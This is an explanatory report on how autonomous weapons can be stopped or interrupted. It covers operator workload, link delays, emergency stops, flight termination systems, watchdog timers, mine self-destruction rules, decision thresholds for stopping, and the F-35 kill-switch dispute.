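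In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how well people keep track of a group of drones. In two online studies, a total of 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to say what colour it was. Adding or removing a few drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight or more, accuracy fell, and several participants described feeling stressed or panicked. Suddenly giving an operator another dozen drones may therefore slow down the supervision of all of them. The study does not show how many drones are too many, and Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit impractical because it depends on the task, the controls and how the drones behave.

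Military trials have gone much further. *GURU* (2026) describes a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots. The supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Boulanin and colleagues cite an older staffing rule from research on robots, which calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload (the equipment or weapon it carries) and one safety officer. Under that rule, 100 drones with one payload each would need 201 people. The gap is so wide partly because directing robots through a mission is a different task from monitoring each one closely. One person may be able to direct 100 robots without being able to notice that one of them has picked the wrong target.

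A single command that stops the whole group would save the operator from identifying the faulty drone, but it would also stop the drones that were working properly.

### When the link is slow or broken

Transmission took only 0.2 seconds in the gun example, but over a poor link it can take longer than any other step. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that a remote operator can perceive the machine only through the interface. A slow link therefore delays both the picture the operator needs to notice a problem and the command to stop the weapon.

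Distance alone adds little delay on most battlefields, because radio waves travel 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. A relay through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, adds roughly a quarter of a second each way. The gun would fire five more rounds during that half-second round trip. Processing the video usually takes even longer.

Many radio links need a clear line between the two antennas, so a hill or a row of buildings may cut off a ground robot or a low-flying drone. Seawater absorbs most radio signals, so submerged vehicles generally have to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second in the sea. If an underwater weapon is 15 kilometres from its operator, news of a fault takes ten seconds to arrive and the stop command takes another ten. The ICRC notes that civilian operators let robots work by themselves in space and the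 deep sea because such delays rule out direct control. A survey robot can usually wait 20 seconds for a correction, but an armed torpedo may hit something before the stop command arrives.

Jamming drowns out the signal with noise, but a transmitter can keep repeating the command. Suppose it sends the command five times a second and one message in ten gets through. The command then takes two seconds on average to arrive, with about a one-in-three chance of taking longer. This calculation assumes that each message has the same independent chance of getting through, but real jamming may block every message for as long as it lasts. During a 30-second blackout, the gun would fire another 300 rounds.

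Losing the link also prevents the operator from knowing what the weapon is doing. A frozen picture can look like a live one in which nothing is happening, and without confirmation, the operator cannot tell whether the weapon has stopped. The display therefore needs to show how old its information is, and the inhibiting device needs to send confirmation once it has worked.

Armed forces want weapons that keep working when communications and satellite navigation are unavailable. *GURU* mentions DARPA trials in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, some of them under these conditions. An armed aircraft that can keep operating this way needs a stop mechanism that works without a communications link.

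### Does the power to interrupt amount to control?

Many critics argue that having a finger on the button does not by itself give a person control of the weapon. A roboticist interviewed by FES, a German political foundation, says that such a weapon is technically under human control, but not meaningfully so unless the arrangement allows for people's limited attention and reaction times. He cites a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian while its safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road for hours and intervene if necessary, was not paying attention. He thinks nobody could have stayed attentive for that long under those conditions.

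On this argument, a person controls an attack only if their judgement can affect whether it happens. A stop button gives a supervisor that influence only if they notice a mistake, understand it and act before the harm is done. The ICRC therefore asks that supervisors have situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a working communication link or physical controls. Without these, a stop button mainly ensures that someone can be blamed. The ICRC adds that supervision is "not a magic bullet" even when an operator has all of them, because people trust machines too much and may come to feel that the machine is responsible for the outcome.

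Defenders of supervision reply that this argument applies only to bad supervision. Boulanin and colleagues agree that a human supervisor cannot be the only safeguard in most situations, but they still consider supervision necessary. They report that people do better when they are actively involved, for example when searching for something specific, and when they have learned where the machine tends to fail. Research outside the military is consistent with this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-trust and four without. All four had experts doing realistic work in their own field. When other studies with such experts did find over-trust, it was much weaker. Many of the studies with stronger evidence used paid online workers who had no stake in the result.

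An informed operator has a real chance to prevent a mistake if the weapon is slow. For example, a munition might circle over open sea, show its operator a clear picture of the ship it has selected, and wait two minutes before diving. The ICRC accepts that supervision may be meaningful when there is enough time to override or deactivate the weapon before it fires.

However, critics can answer that an operator who has two minutes to object could use them to approve the attack instead. Requiring approval would be safer whenever the operator's attention lapsed. The ICRC also considers direct human control over targeting the most effective option. A failed link would block a veto as well as an approval, which undercuts the best argument for settling for a veto, that the link may fail before approval can arrive.

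The two sides disagree less about what control requires than about how often combat allows it, which can be measured for a particular weapon. If ordinary operators near the end of a long shift, with a link as poor as they would have in combat, can reliably stop the weapon before it does harm, their ability to interrupt it counts as control. A gun that has seconds to hit an incoming missile would fail this test for its first burst, although the crew might still prevent later ones. Any control people have over that first burst comes from the limits they set before switching the gun to automatic.

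## How do the different kinds of device work?

A stop device needs a trigger, a signal path and a part to disable, such as the power supply, steering or fuze. Engineers most trust simple devices that work separately from the machine's main computer and stop the machine if the device loses power or signal. Most public knowledge of how well stops perform comes from factories, missile test ranges and minefields, because armed forces publish little about the stops on their autonomous weapons.

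### Emergency stops on machines and ground robots

The emergency stop on a factory machine is usually a large red button. A current flows through it while the machine runs. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, and a relay (an electrically operated switch) then disconnects the motors. A broken wire has the same effect. This may stop the machine unnecessarily, but it reveals the fault before anyone needs the button.

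IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, the controls use the motors to bring the machine to rest and only then cut the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on, so it does not count as an emergency stop.

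Suppose a gun turret is turning at 60 degrees a second when someone presses the button. If it coasts evenly to a stop over two seconds, it turns another 60 degrees. If the motor brakes it evenly in half a second, it turns only 15 more. A category 1 stop is better here, but it relies on the motor controller, which may be the part that has failed. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the turret has stopped. In either case, they can have the button cut power to the firing circuit immediately.

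Cutting the power to a ground robot on a slope stops its motors, but the robot may still roll. Amusement rides avoid this with brakes that need power to stay open, so losing power clamps them shut. A robot can use the same kind of brake.

Walking up to a malfunctioning armed robot to press a button is dangerous, so the operator needs a wireless stop. In the safer design, the transmitter sends a steady "keep running" signal, and the receiver on the robot holds the power relay closed only while that signal arrives. The signal stops arriving if the operator presses the button, the transmitter's battery runs out, or the robot drives out of range. The robot then stands still with its motors off until someone resets the stop. Resetting it should allow a restart but not trigger one.

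The usual mechanical weakness is the relay, whose contacts can weld shut. Two relays in series reduce this risk because either can break the circuit. A more basic weakness is that somebody has to press the button in time. European Union law requires an emergency stop on most machines but exempts those where it would not reduce the risk. That law does not cover weapons, but the same reasoning applies to a gun that finishes its burst before anyone can react.

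### Flight termination systems

A missile that veers off course during a test may be only seconds from a road or a town. US test ranges therefore require many missiles, rockets and target drones to carry a flight termination system, a separate set of equipment that ends the flight on a radio command. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets common rules for these systems. The range's safety staff control the system, and the missile's developer may not activate it without their approval.

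The safety officer follows the vehicle on tracking displays. If the vehicle threatens a protected area, the officer sends an "arm" command and then a "terminate" command. The receiver ignores "terminate" unless it has already received "arm". Its output goes straight to the arming device, bypassing the guidance computer. On the Space Shuttle's boosters, a capacitor then discharged into a detonator, and an explosive charge cut the casing open along about 70 per cent of its length. Range safety officers used this system in 1986 to destroy the two boosters that flew on after the shuttle *Challenger* broke up.

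Explosives are not always necessary. According to the standard, it may be preferable to move an aircraft's control surfaces so that it can no longer glide. Either way, the termination must be irrevocable, and the debris must fall where it endangers nobody. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination, during which a missile flying at 300 metres per second travels 75 metres. The officer's reaction time and delays in the tracking system add to this delay.

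The Range Commanders Council requires a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. This means the system should fail no more than once in 1,000 uses, and the evidence should be strong enough that a less reliable system would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing it. Proving this by launches alone would be impractical, so the Council's standard treats the target as met if the developer follows the standard's design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight. The 0.999 is therefore mainly a prediction from the design and the component tests rather than a measured rate of successful terminations.

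Much of that reliability comes from duplicating nearly every part. Suppose each of two chains, with its own receiver, battery and wiring, fails 3 times in 100. If the failures are independent, both chains fail together in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of cases, which just meets the reliability target. But if a single event such as a fire disables both chains on one flight in 500, the system falls short of that target however good its parts are. The standard therefore calls for as much physical separation as possible, such as by placing the chains on opposite sides of the vehicle. The chains may share an antenna, and safety staff can approve a single explosive charge if separate detonators set it off from each end.

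The termination system also has to keep working when the rest of the vehicle fails. A drone with an autopilot needs a termination link that is independent of its ordinary control link. The operator can also end the flight through the ordinary link, but that link must not be able to override the independent one. The radio signal has to be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than the receiver needs, in nearly every direction around the vehicle.

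Weapons built for combat generally do without such a system because it takes up space, adds weight, and commanders worry that an enemy could trigger it. On test ranges, the Range Commanders Council also requires a terminated drone to come down inside a marked hazard area that the range can evacuate, and a battlefield may have no such area.

### Calling off a munition in flight

Operators of some weapons, such as Patriot, can abort a munition after launch. The command usually travels over the munition's ordinary data link to its guidance computer, which then steers the munition away, disables its fuze or destroys it. Some loitering munitions have a "wave-off", which makes them climb away from the target and resume circling. This is the least drastic result any of these devices can produce, because the munition remains usable and the operator can change their mind. However, like a recall order,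 it leaves a live weapon under the control of the same computer that selected the wrong target.

Steering away takes time. If a diving munition can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the pull of gravity, the distance it can shift its point of impact is half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time left:

sideways distance = ½ × 20 × time²

| Time left before impact | Greatest shift in the point of impact |
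|---|---|
| 3 s | 90 m |
| 2 s | 40 m |
| 1 s | 10 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 m |

A command that arrives three seconds before impact can make the munition miss a bus by a wide margin, but if it arrives one second before, the munition lands 10 metres away, close enough for many warheads to kill the passengers. A command that late would do more good by disabling the fuze.

The link is also least reliable at that point, because the munition is flying low. Unlike a flight termination system, an in-flight abort often has no separate receiver, so a fault in the main radio or computer can also disable the abort. Manufacturers advertise the feature, but there seem to be no public figures on how often it works in combat.

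### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer stops a machine whose software has frozen. It is a small counter, preferably on its own circuit, that counts down to zero. The software sends it a signal at regular intervals, and each signal resets the count. If the signals stop, the count reaches zero and the timer cuts the power or restarts the computer. With a signal every 50 milliseconds and a count of 200 milliseconds, the timer acts within a fifth of a second of the last signal. No person has to notice the fault, which removes the two longest parts of stopping time.

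A watchdog on a weapon should block weapon release as well as restart the computer, because the restarted software might resume searching for targets. The block should stay in place until a person has checked the weapon and cleared the fault.

A watchdog timer detects only missing signals, so it won't catch software that has mistaken a bus for a tank but still sends its signals on time. It can also miss a partial freeze if the part of the software that sends the signal keeps running after the part that tracks targets has frozen. Programmers can prevent this by having the software send the signal only when every critical task has just finished.

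The Range Commanders Council suggests a similar arrangement for vehicles that decide by themselves when to end a flight. An independent circuit can monitor the processors and terminate the flight if they stop handling data normally. The standard does not require a second copy of this circuit.

### Limits of area and time

Some range vehicles carry an autonomous flight termination system, which works without the officer and the radio command. A unit on board compares the vehicle's position and motion with rules that people loaded before launch. It ends the flight if the vehicle violates a rule, behaves erratically or starts to break up. These units are a useful comparison for weapons that nobody can reach, because their engineering requirements are public.

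The Range Commanders Council allows the unit to replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The unit needs at least two independent sources of tracking data, and gaps in the data may last no more than three seconds. If the unit relied on satellite navigation alone, a wrong position could let the vehicle leave the permitted area undetected.

A weapon keeps moving after it crosses a boundary, so the boundary has to lie some distance short of the people it protects. Suppose a munition is flying level at 50 metres per second, 500 metres above the ground, when its tracking fails for three seconds. It covers 150 metres before the data return, and another 12.5 metres if termination takes 250 milliseconds. It then falls for about ten seconds and, without air resistance, travels about 505 metres further. The boundary would have to be nearly 670 metres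 from the nearest house, with extra for wind. Most of that distance comes from the fall, so flying lower would shorten it more than better tracking would.

A time limit is simpler than a geographic limit because it needs only a clock, so jamming and false position data don't affect it. But it doesn't control where the weapon goes before time runs out. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour can be 33 kilometres from its launch point after 20 minutes. The two limits therefore work better together, though a weapon within both can still attack the wrong vehicle, even in the first minute.

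When a weapon reaches a limit, what it does next depends on its safe state. A small munition with little fuel left may only be able to crash or destroy itself.

### Behaviour on loss of link

A weapon can also have a set response to losing contact with its operator. On test ranges, the receiver usually ends the flight if a regular signal is missing for longer than a set time. This limit depends on how fast the vehicle could reach a protected area. A shorter limit reduces how far an uncontrolled vehicle can fly but causes more false stops during brief dropouts.

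Requiring two receivers to agree that the signal is lost makes false stops less likely. The Range Commanders Council describes an arrangement called cross-strapping, in which each receiver blocks the other from acting on a lost signal until both have lost it. Suppose the receivers fail independently, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a loss during a flight and the same chance of missing a real one. If either can end the flight alone, the chance of a false stop is about 2 in 1,000, and the chance of missing a real loss is 1 in a million. If both must agree, the chance of a false stop falls to 1 in a million, but the chance of missing a real loss rises to about 2 in 1,000. In either arrangement, the lost-link function must not block a direct command to terminate.

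A lost-power response works in much the same way, but it must act while some power remains. If a component shuts down after one millisecond without adequate voltage, then under the standard, the stop triggers after half a millisecond.

Neither response transfers easily to a weapon in combat. A munition that destroys itself whenever it loses its link is useless wherever the enemy jams radio signals, so a military may prefer one that returns, circles or continues its mission. Continuing the mission also counts as a "loss-of-link behaviour", although it does not stop the weapon. Buyers and inspectors should therefore ask which response the manufacturer has chosen and whether crews can change it.

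### Fuze safety

Nearly every explosive munition has a device that keeps the warhead from going off too early. The US standard MIL-STD-1316 and its NATO counterpart, STANAG 4187, call for at least two independent safety features in a fuze, each released by a different physical condition. In an artillery shell, these conditions are typically the violent acceleration in the barrel and the spin that follows. A shell that falls off a lorry gets a jolt but no spin, so it does not arm. A loitering munition launches more gently, so its fuze has to rely on other conditions, such as airspeed.

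The rules for a flight termination system reverse this logic, because the danger there is that the charge fails to arm. If the system arms after the vehicle has started moving, the Range Commanders Council allows arming to depend on at most three independent events. None of these events may come from the guidance computer or another vehicle system whose failure could prevent arming, unless that system meets the same standards as the termination system.

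An armed fuze, like a released safety catch, can help to stop an attack only if it can return to its safe state. This is technically possible. On vehicles that return from space, any termination system with explosives must have an arming device that can return to "safe" after landing, and staff must be able to check that it has done so. A loitering munition that returns after an unsuccessful search needs the same ability so that its crew does not have to handle a live warhead.

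### The mine rule and its arithmetic

A mine stays in place until a person or vehicle sets it off, and nobody can recall it. States have therefore set a numerical rule for the mechanisms that disable mines automatically, in *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place. The rule covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and those that soldiers lay outside marked and guarded areas.

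No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation feature as a backup. With both together, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. The required quality of the backup follows from these figures:

share still working = share that fails to self-destruct × share of those in which the backup also fails

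0.001 = 0.1 × 0.01

If an army scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but only 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do remain, the backup can fail in no more than 1 in 100 of them. The backup can be less reliable if fewer mines fail to self-destruct. If only 2 per cent fail, the backup could fail in 1 in 20 of those and the army would still meet the 120-day limit. However reliable the backup is, no more than 10 per cent of the mines may fail to self-destruct.

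A battery makes a good backup to self-destruction because it only has to go flat for a mine that needs electricity to explode to stop working. Self-destruction requires the mine's clock to run, its circuit to close and its detonator to fire. If the battery fails early and prevents self-destruction, the same fault also disables the mine. A fault that makes the battery drain too slowly would be much worse.

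The percentages apply to activated mines, so they exclude a mine that never armed, although its explosive is still there. A mine that no longer functions "as a mine" may also contain all of its explosive. *Amended Protocol II* does ban self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device (which explodes when someone tampers with the mine) can still work after the mine has deactivated. It sets no percentages for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup, but both only "to the extent feasible".

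An autonomous munition could follow the same approach on a shorter schedule, since thirty days is far too long for one that comes down beside a village. It might destroy itself at the end of its flight and, in case that fails, have a battery that runs out a few hours later.

### How self-destruction performs in the field

The M85, an Israeli bomblet that artillery shells scatter over a wide area, is the best-known example. If it fails to explode on landing, a self-destruct device should set it off. The Israeli news site Ynetnews reported that the manufacturer claimed a dud rate below 1 per cent. In Norwegian tests in 2006, the rate was slightly above 1 per cent. But *M85* (2007), a study by Norwegian People's Aid, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the consultancy C King Associates, concluded that the rate in combat was probably about 10 per cent.

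Part of the gap may come from conditions that tests leave out. Critics blame rough terrain and shells that do not open properly, according to Ynetnews. The bomblets that Israel fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 were also six or seven years older than those in the Norwegian tests. Field counts may also have mixed different models. Human Rights Watch reports that Israel made at least two versions of the M85 and that only the newer one has the self-destruct device, so a count that confused them would make the device look less reliable than it is. Norwegian People's Aid was campaigning for a ban on cluster munitions at the time, but it carried out the study with a government research institute, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely.

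The 10 per cent figure is the share of bomblets in which both the main fuze and the self-destruct device failed. If the main fuze failed 20 per cent of the time, the device would have worked in half of the cases where it was needed. The M77, an American bomblet similar to the older M85, failed in 5 to 23 per cent of tests, according to Human Rights Watch. The M85's combat failure rate falls within that range, so the device may have helped much less than its makers expected, although test and combat rates are not strictly comparable.

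In a notice accompanying the study's re-release, Norwegian People's Aid argued that even a 1 per cent failure rate would be too high. At that rate, all the cluster munitions used over southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds, and at 10 per cent they would have left about 400,000. The organisation also warned that complicated self-destruct mechanisms can make duds less predictable for the people who clear them.

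Figures for self-destructing mines are even less certain. US forces reported using about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. POGO, a US group that monitors government, used the report to compare expected and actual duds. The stated dud rate of 0.01 per cent implied about 12 duds in total, but a contractor found 1,977 while clearing one of seven battlefield sectors in Kuwait.

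Even if no other sector contained duds, 1,977 duds out of 118,000 mines is 1.7 per cent, nearly 170 times the stated rate. If every sector had been equally bad, the rate would have been about 12 per cent, but there is no reason to assume US forces spread their mines evenly. The Department of Defense complained of factual inaccuracies and speculation in a draft of the report and did not accept the dud figures. Some of the mines may also have had flat batteries by the time the contractor found them. The count is therefore better evidence of how often self-destruction failed than of how many mines could still kill.

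The two cases suggest that the failure rate in combat can be at least ten times the rate from tests or specifications. Neither case involved a modern autonomous weapon, but a self-destruct device in a loitering munition would face the same problems of ageing parts and hard landings.

### Hardware outside the weapon's software

A stop carried out by the weapon's own software costs little to add, and it can slow a robot down before cutting the power or send a drone to the emptiest field within reach. Its weakness is that it depends on the same computer that has malfunctioned. If a fault has frozen the computer, the stop command may wait in a queue without being carried out.

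A hardware stop, such as a relay that disconnects the firing circuit, bypasses the computer, so it works whether the software is running correctly, malfunctioning or frozen. It also stays the same when a manufacturer retrains the weapon's target recognition, whereas a stop inside that software would need new tests after each change. However, a relay acts the same way whether a drone is above a field or a school, and it adds weight and another part that can fail.

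Hardware faults can also disturb software in ways that ordinary testing misses. The Range Commanders Council requires developers to consider a single flipped bit in memory, a flood of random messages, a processor that jumps to the wrong instruction, and a voltage slightly too low for the chips to behave predictably. Termination software must not have hidden features, and independent reviewers must check it before production and after every change. Few weapon developers would want to apply all this to a large target-recognition program, but a small program that only stops the weapon is much easier to check.

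Whether a device is separate from the main computer therefore matters more than whether it runs on software. An autonomous flight termination unit runs on software, but it has its own processor and a narrow task. A hardware switch controlled by the main computer has neither advantage. A sensible design for a ground robot would use both software and hardware. The software would stop the robot gently, and a separate timer would cut the power two seconds later whether or not the software had worked. The timer would limit the delay to two seconds if the software failed, and otherwise would only ensure that the robot stayed off.

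### Musandu's switching rules

In an early proposal, *Humanitarian Algorithms*, the independent researcher Musandu (2014) put nearly all the stops into software. He was responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack and blocks those that break the rules. Musandu thought this would slow the weapon down and fail to cover too many situations. He wanted the weapon to stay switched off until the target had passed the checks.

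Each time the weapon senses a target, it creates a "codified key". This is a record of the time, the target's features and behaviour, whether it seems hostile, friendly or neutral, and what other weapons are nearby. The software compares the key with 14 switching rules. Some permit an attack, and one of them does so only by inviting a human operator to carry it out. Nine deal with stopping or restraining the weapon:

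| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid the attack | Do not attack |
| The weapon can no longer move, or people who are not hostile capture it | Disarm |
| The weapon can no longer move | Self-destruct |
| Hostile forces capture the weapon | Self-destruct |
| The target surrenders | Keep tracking but do not attack |
| A missile in flight recognises that its target is a mistake | Abort |
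| A ceasefire begins | End hostilities, in conjunction with a command centre |
| The key shows a fault in the sensors, hardware or software | Do not start the attack |
| A new key overrides an earlier one | Switch off any attack not yet started or finished |

If a key triggers more than one rule, the software treats this as a "key clash", cancels any action it has not yet carried out and waits for another key. This precaution causes trouble in the rules as written. For example, a robot with a broken track can no longer move, which triggers both disarming and self-destruction. Read literally, the rules clash, so the robot does neither. The next key will show the same broken track and produce the same clash.

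Waiting is also safe only before launch, because a missile in flight keeps going. If its target surrenders just as a ceasefire begins, two rules require restraint, and the conflict between them could cancel both. An order of priority would solve this by ranking any stop above any attack and the safest stop above the others. Musandu includes an override rule but no such ranking.

A harder problem is that all the rules depend on the same sensors. In the proposal's example, a missile is launched to kill a man planting a roadside bomb, but on the way its software identifies the "man" as a toddler playing marbles and aborts the attack. The software had already misidentified the child once, so the abort works only if a closer look corrects the error. The proposal offers no evidence of how often it would.

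Musandu left out source code and any specific implementation to keep the scheme open to all kinds of hardware, and he reports no tests. The scheme remains unproven by his own standard, because he argues that nobody can tell whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law until engineers have taken it apart, examined its code and run it. His suggestion to put the switch on each missile as well as on the drone that carries it is still worth keeping, because the switch could then still stop a missile after launch. So is his suggestion that the weapon store its keys, which would give investigators a record of what it had sensed before an accident.

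### The types compared

The entries below describe typical designs, and a particular weapon may differ. "Reversible" means the weapon can return to use without major repair.

| Type | Needs a link? | Needs a person? | Reversible? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Only if wireless | Yes | Yes | Somebody has to press it in time |
| Flight termination by radio | Yes | Yes | No | Needs empty ground below |
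| Abort of a munition in flight | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Little time, and often a shared radio and computer |
| Watchdog timer | No | No | Yes | Detects frozen software but not wrong decisions |
| Area limit | No, but needs position data | No, once set | Depends on the response | A false position |
| Time limit | No | No, once set | Depends on the response | Does not control where the weapon goes |
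| Response to a lost link | Acts when the link fails | No, once set | Depends on the response | False stops under jamming |
| Fuze safety | No | No | Only if the fuze can return to safe | No effect once the fuze has armed |
| Self-destruction | No | No | No | Fails more often in combat than in tests |
| Self-deactivation | No | No | No | Slow, and leaves the explosive behind |
| Software switching rules | Only for some rules | Only for some rules | Depends on the rule | Rely on the sensors and software that may be at fault |

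## When can a stop do harm, and who else could trigger it?

A stop does harm when the stopped weapon is dangerous, as a falling drone is, or when stopping it leaves people without protection they need. The decision to stop therefore depends on how likely a fault is, and on how much harm would come from stopping a working weapon or failing to stop a faulty one. An enemy who gains control of the device can disarm the weapon's owner, and a supplier or ally may have a similar power without the device.

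### No single safe state

If a 15-kilogram drone loses power 120 metres above a market, it falls for about five seconds and, ignoring air resistance, hits the ground at roughly 175 kilometres an hour. Flying it to a field first would be safer, but only if its navigation works, and a navigation fault may be why it has to be stopped.

A boat stays afloat when its engine stops, but wind and current keep moving it. A current of one metre per second toward a shipping lane would carry an armed boat into the lane from a kilometre away in about 17 minutes. Other vessels can also hit a stopped boat. In a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat ran into another that had stalled. An anchor holds only where the water is shallow enough, and holding position under power requires working controls.

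Stopping a ship's missile-defence gun shifts the danger to the crew. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last six kilometres in 20 seconds. If the gun needs 30 seconds to restart after a false stop, the ship has to rely on whatever other defences it has. Blocking only the doubtful engagement would leave the gun free to fire at other targets, but that doesn't help if the fault affects every target.

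Disabling a munition on the ground can protect some people and endanger others. Bystanders are safest if it doesn't explode while they are near. The people who later clear the area would prefer to find no explosive, and the owner wants to keep the enemy from reusing the explosive or studying the electronics. Self-destruction suits the clearance team and the owner when it works, but the fragments can injure bystanders. Self-neutralisation spares the bystanders but leaves the munition for a child or an enemy to find. A munition could use sensors to select between the two according to whether people are nearby, but those sensors may already have mistaken a civilian for a target.

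### When stopping is worth the loss

Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a probability p that the weapon is faulty. Let H be the harm that a stop would avert if the weapon is faulty, and L the loss from stopping it if it is healthy. Averaged over many such cases, leaving the weapon alone costs p × H, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × L. Stopping is better when the first figure is larger, which happens when:

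p > L ÷ (L + H)

When a loitering munition is searching for military lorries near a town, a false stop wastes the munition and may let a lorry escape, whereas a wrong strike could kill a busload of people. If the loss from a false stop (L) is 1 and the harm from leaving a faulty weapon running (H) is 9, the supervisor should stop the munition once the probability of a fault exceeds 0.1. The threshold is higher for a ship's gun during a missile attack, with no friendly aircraft or other vessels in range. A false stop could lead to the loss of the ship, while a faulty gun would mostly waste ammunition. If L is 9 and H is 1, the threshold is 0.9.

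The same evidence can therefore justify opposite decisions. With a 20 per cent chance of a fault, the costs are:

| | Munition near a town | Ship's gun under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for stopping | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average cost of leaving it alone | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Average cost of stopping it | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 |
| Better choice | Stop | Leave it alone |

This rule assumes that stopping the weapon does no damage. If stopping causes some harm C whether or not the weapon is faulty, as when a drone falls onto a street, the threshold rises to (L + C) ÷ (L + H). With C at 2, the supervisor of the munition should wait for a 30 per cent chance of a fault instead of 10 per cent. If C is as large as H, stopping is never worthwhile.

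### Why the numbers are hard to estimate

The probability that a warning indicates a real fault depends heavily on how common faults are, which few armed forces can know for a new weapon. Suppose one engagement in 1,000 involves a fault, and a warning light comes on in 90 per cent of those engagements but also in 1 per cent of healthy ones. In 100,000 engagements, the light would come on in 90 with a fault and 999 without, so the chance of a fault when the light is on is only 8 per cent. That is just below the threshold for stopping the munition near the town. If faults were twice as common, the chance would be 15 per cent, and the supervisor should stop the munition.

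H is no easier to estimate, because the supervisor may not know who is in the target area. If L is 1 and H is between 3 and 30, the threshold ranges from 0.25 down to about 0.03. H also shrinks while the supervisor hesitates, since a stop can't avert harm the weapon has already done. L depends on what the enemy does next. The 2003 order that stopped the Patriots from firing did no harm only because no more missiles came.

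Estimating either quantity also requires someone to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, which nobody can do properly in three seconds. Commanders could set a rough threshold for each kind of mission in advance, but it would help only when something suggests a fault. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them, so their L was their own lives, their estimate of p was close to zero, and they would have fired under the rule too.

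### An enemy with access to the stop

An enemy who can trigger a stop can disable the weapon without hitting it. If every weapon in a fleet accepts the same command, one security breach could disable them all. The enemy would also choose the moment when the owner needs them most, so a hostile stop would do more harm than the average accidental one.

In the FUNAG volume, Gallo and Carneiro warn that someone could hide a switch in one of a weapon's thousands of components, sometimes without the manufacturer's knowledge. They add that the same access could make an autonomous weapon attack its owner's forces, which they call a "switch to kill". This is possible in principle, but their evidence is thin. They say about half of the US Department of Defense's suppliers had faced tampering by 2015, but the slide with this figure also counts fraudulent aircraft parts, and criminals selling fake parts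 for profit are a different problem from a state planting a switch. Gallo also ran a security company and led Brazil's defence industry association, and both organisations would probably gain if Brazil strengthened its defence industry, as the essay recommends.

The usual protection for a stop command is authentication, a check that the command comes from somebody authorised to give it. Each check also adds a way for a genuine stop to fail. An operator may have the wrong code, and an allied unit that sees the weapon going wrong may have no code. The check also delays the stop, so a gun firing 10 rounds a second fires 10 more if the check takes one second.

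A poor link makes this worse. Suppose, as in the earlier jamming example, that one message in ten gets through. A command that carries its own proof of authenticity needs only one message to arrive, but if the weapon and the operator have to exchange three messages in a row, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

How strictly a weapon should check a stop command depends on L and H. Rejecting a genuine stop is the worse mistake for the munition near the town, so the check should be quick, while accepting a false one is worse for the ship's gun. A button on the weapon or a simple timer avoids most of this problem because neither needs a radio.

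### The F-35 dispute

A 2025 argument about the F-35, a piloted American fighter rather than an autonomous weapon, shows how a supplier can keep power over a weapon after selling it. In early March, the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and European media asked whether it could also disable its allies' F-35s remotely.

Officials denied in slightly different terms that the F-35 could be blocked remotely. Belgium's defence chief said, "We have no indication that this is possible." The Swiss defence ministry went further and said it was not possible, in a statement that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reproduced as *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*. The Pentagon office that runs the programme then said, "There is no kill switch," as Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

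All of them had reason to reassure the public, because the Pentagon and the manufacturer wanted to keep their customers and the two governments had chosen the jet. A buyer who can't inspect all the software can't rule out a hidden function. However, nobody has produced evidence of a switch, and the United States would hardly need one. *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, an article from the defence news site TWZ, argues that withdrawing support would have much the same effect, only more slowly.

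Buyers have to send many of the jet's sealed electronic parts to designated facilities for maintenance. They also depend on ALIS, a network that manages spare parts and loads the "mission data files", which describe enemy air defences and help the pilot follow a route where radar is least likely to detect the jet. ODIN is gradually replacing ALIS. The files rely on work in US facilities, under US policy. An air force without this support could keep some jets flying for a while by taking parts from others, but the jets still flying would be easier to shoot down.

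TWZ also describes how much the terms differ between buyers. Israel negotiated the right to operate outside the network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. Turkey lost its place in the programme in 2019, mainly for buying Russian air defence missiles, and the United States withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for.

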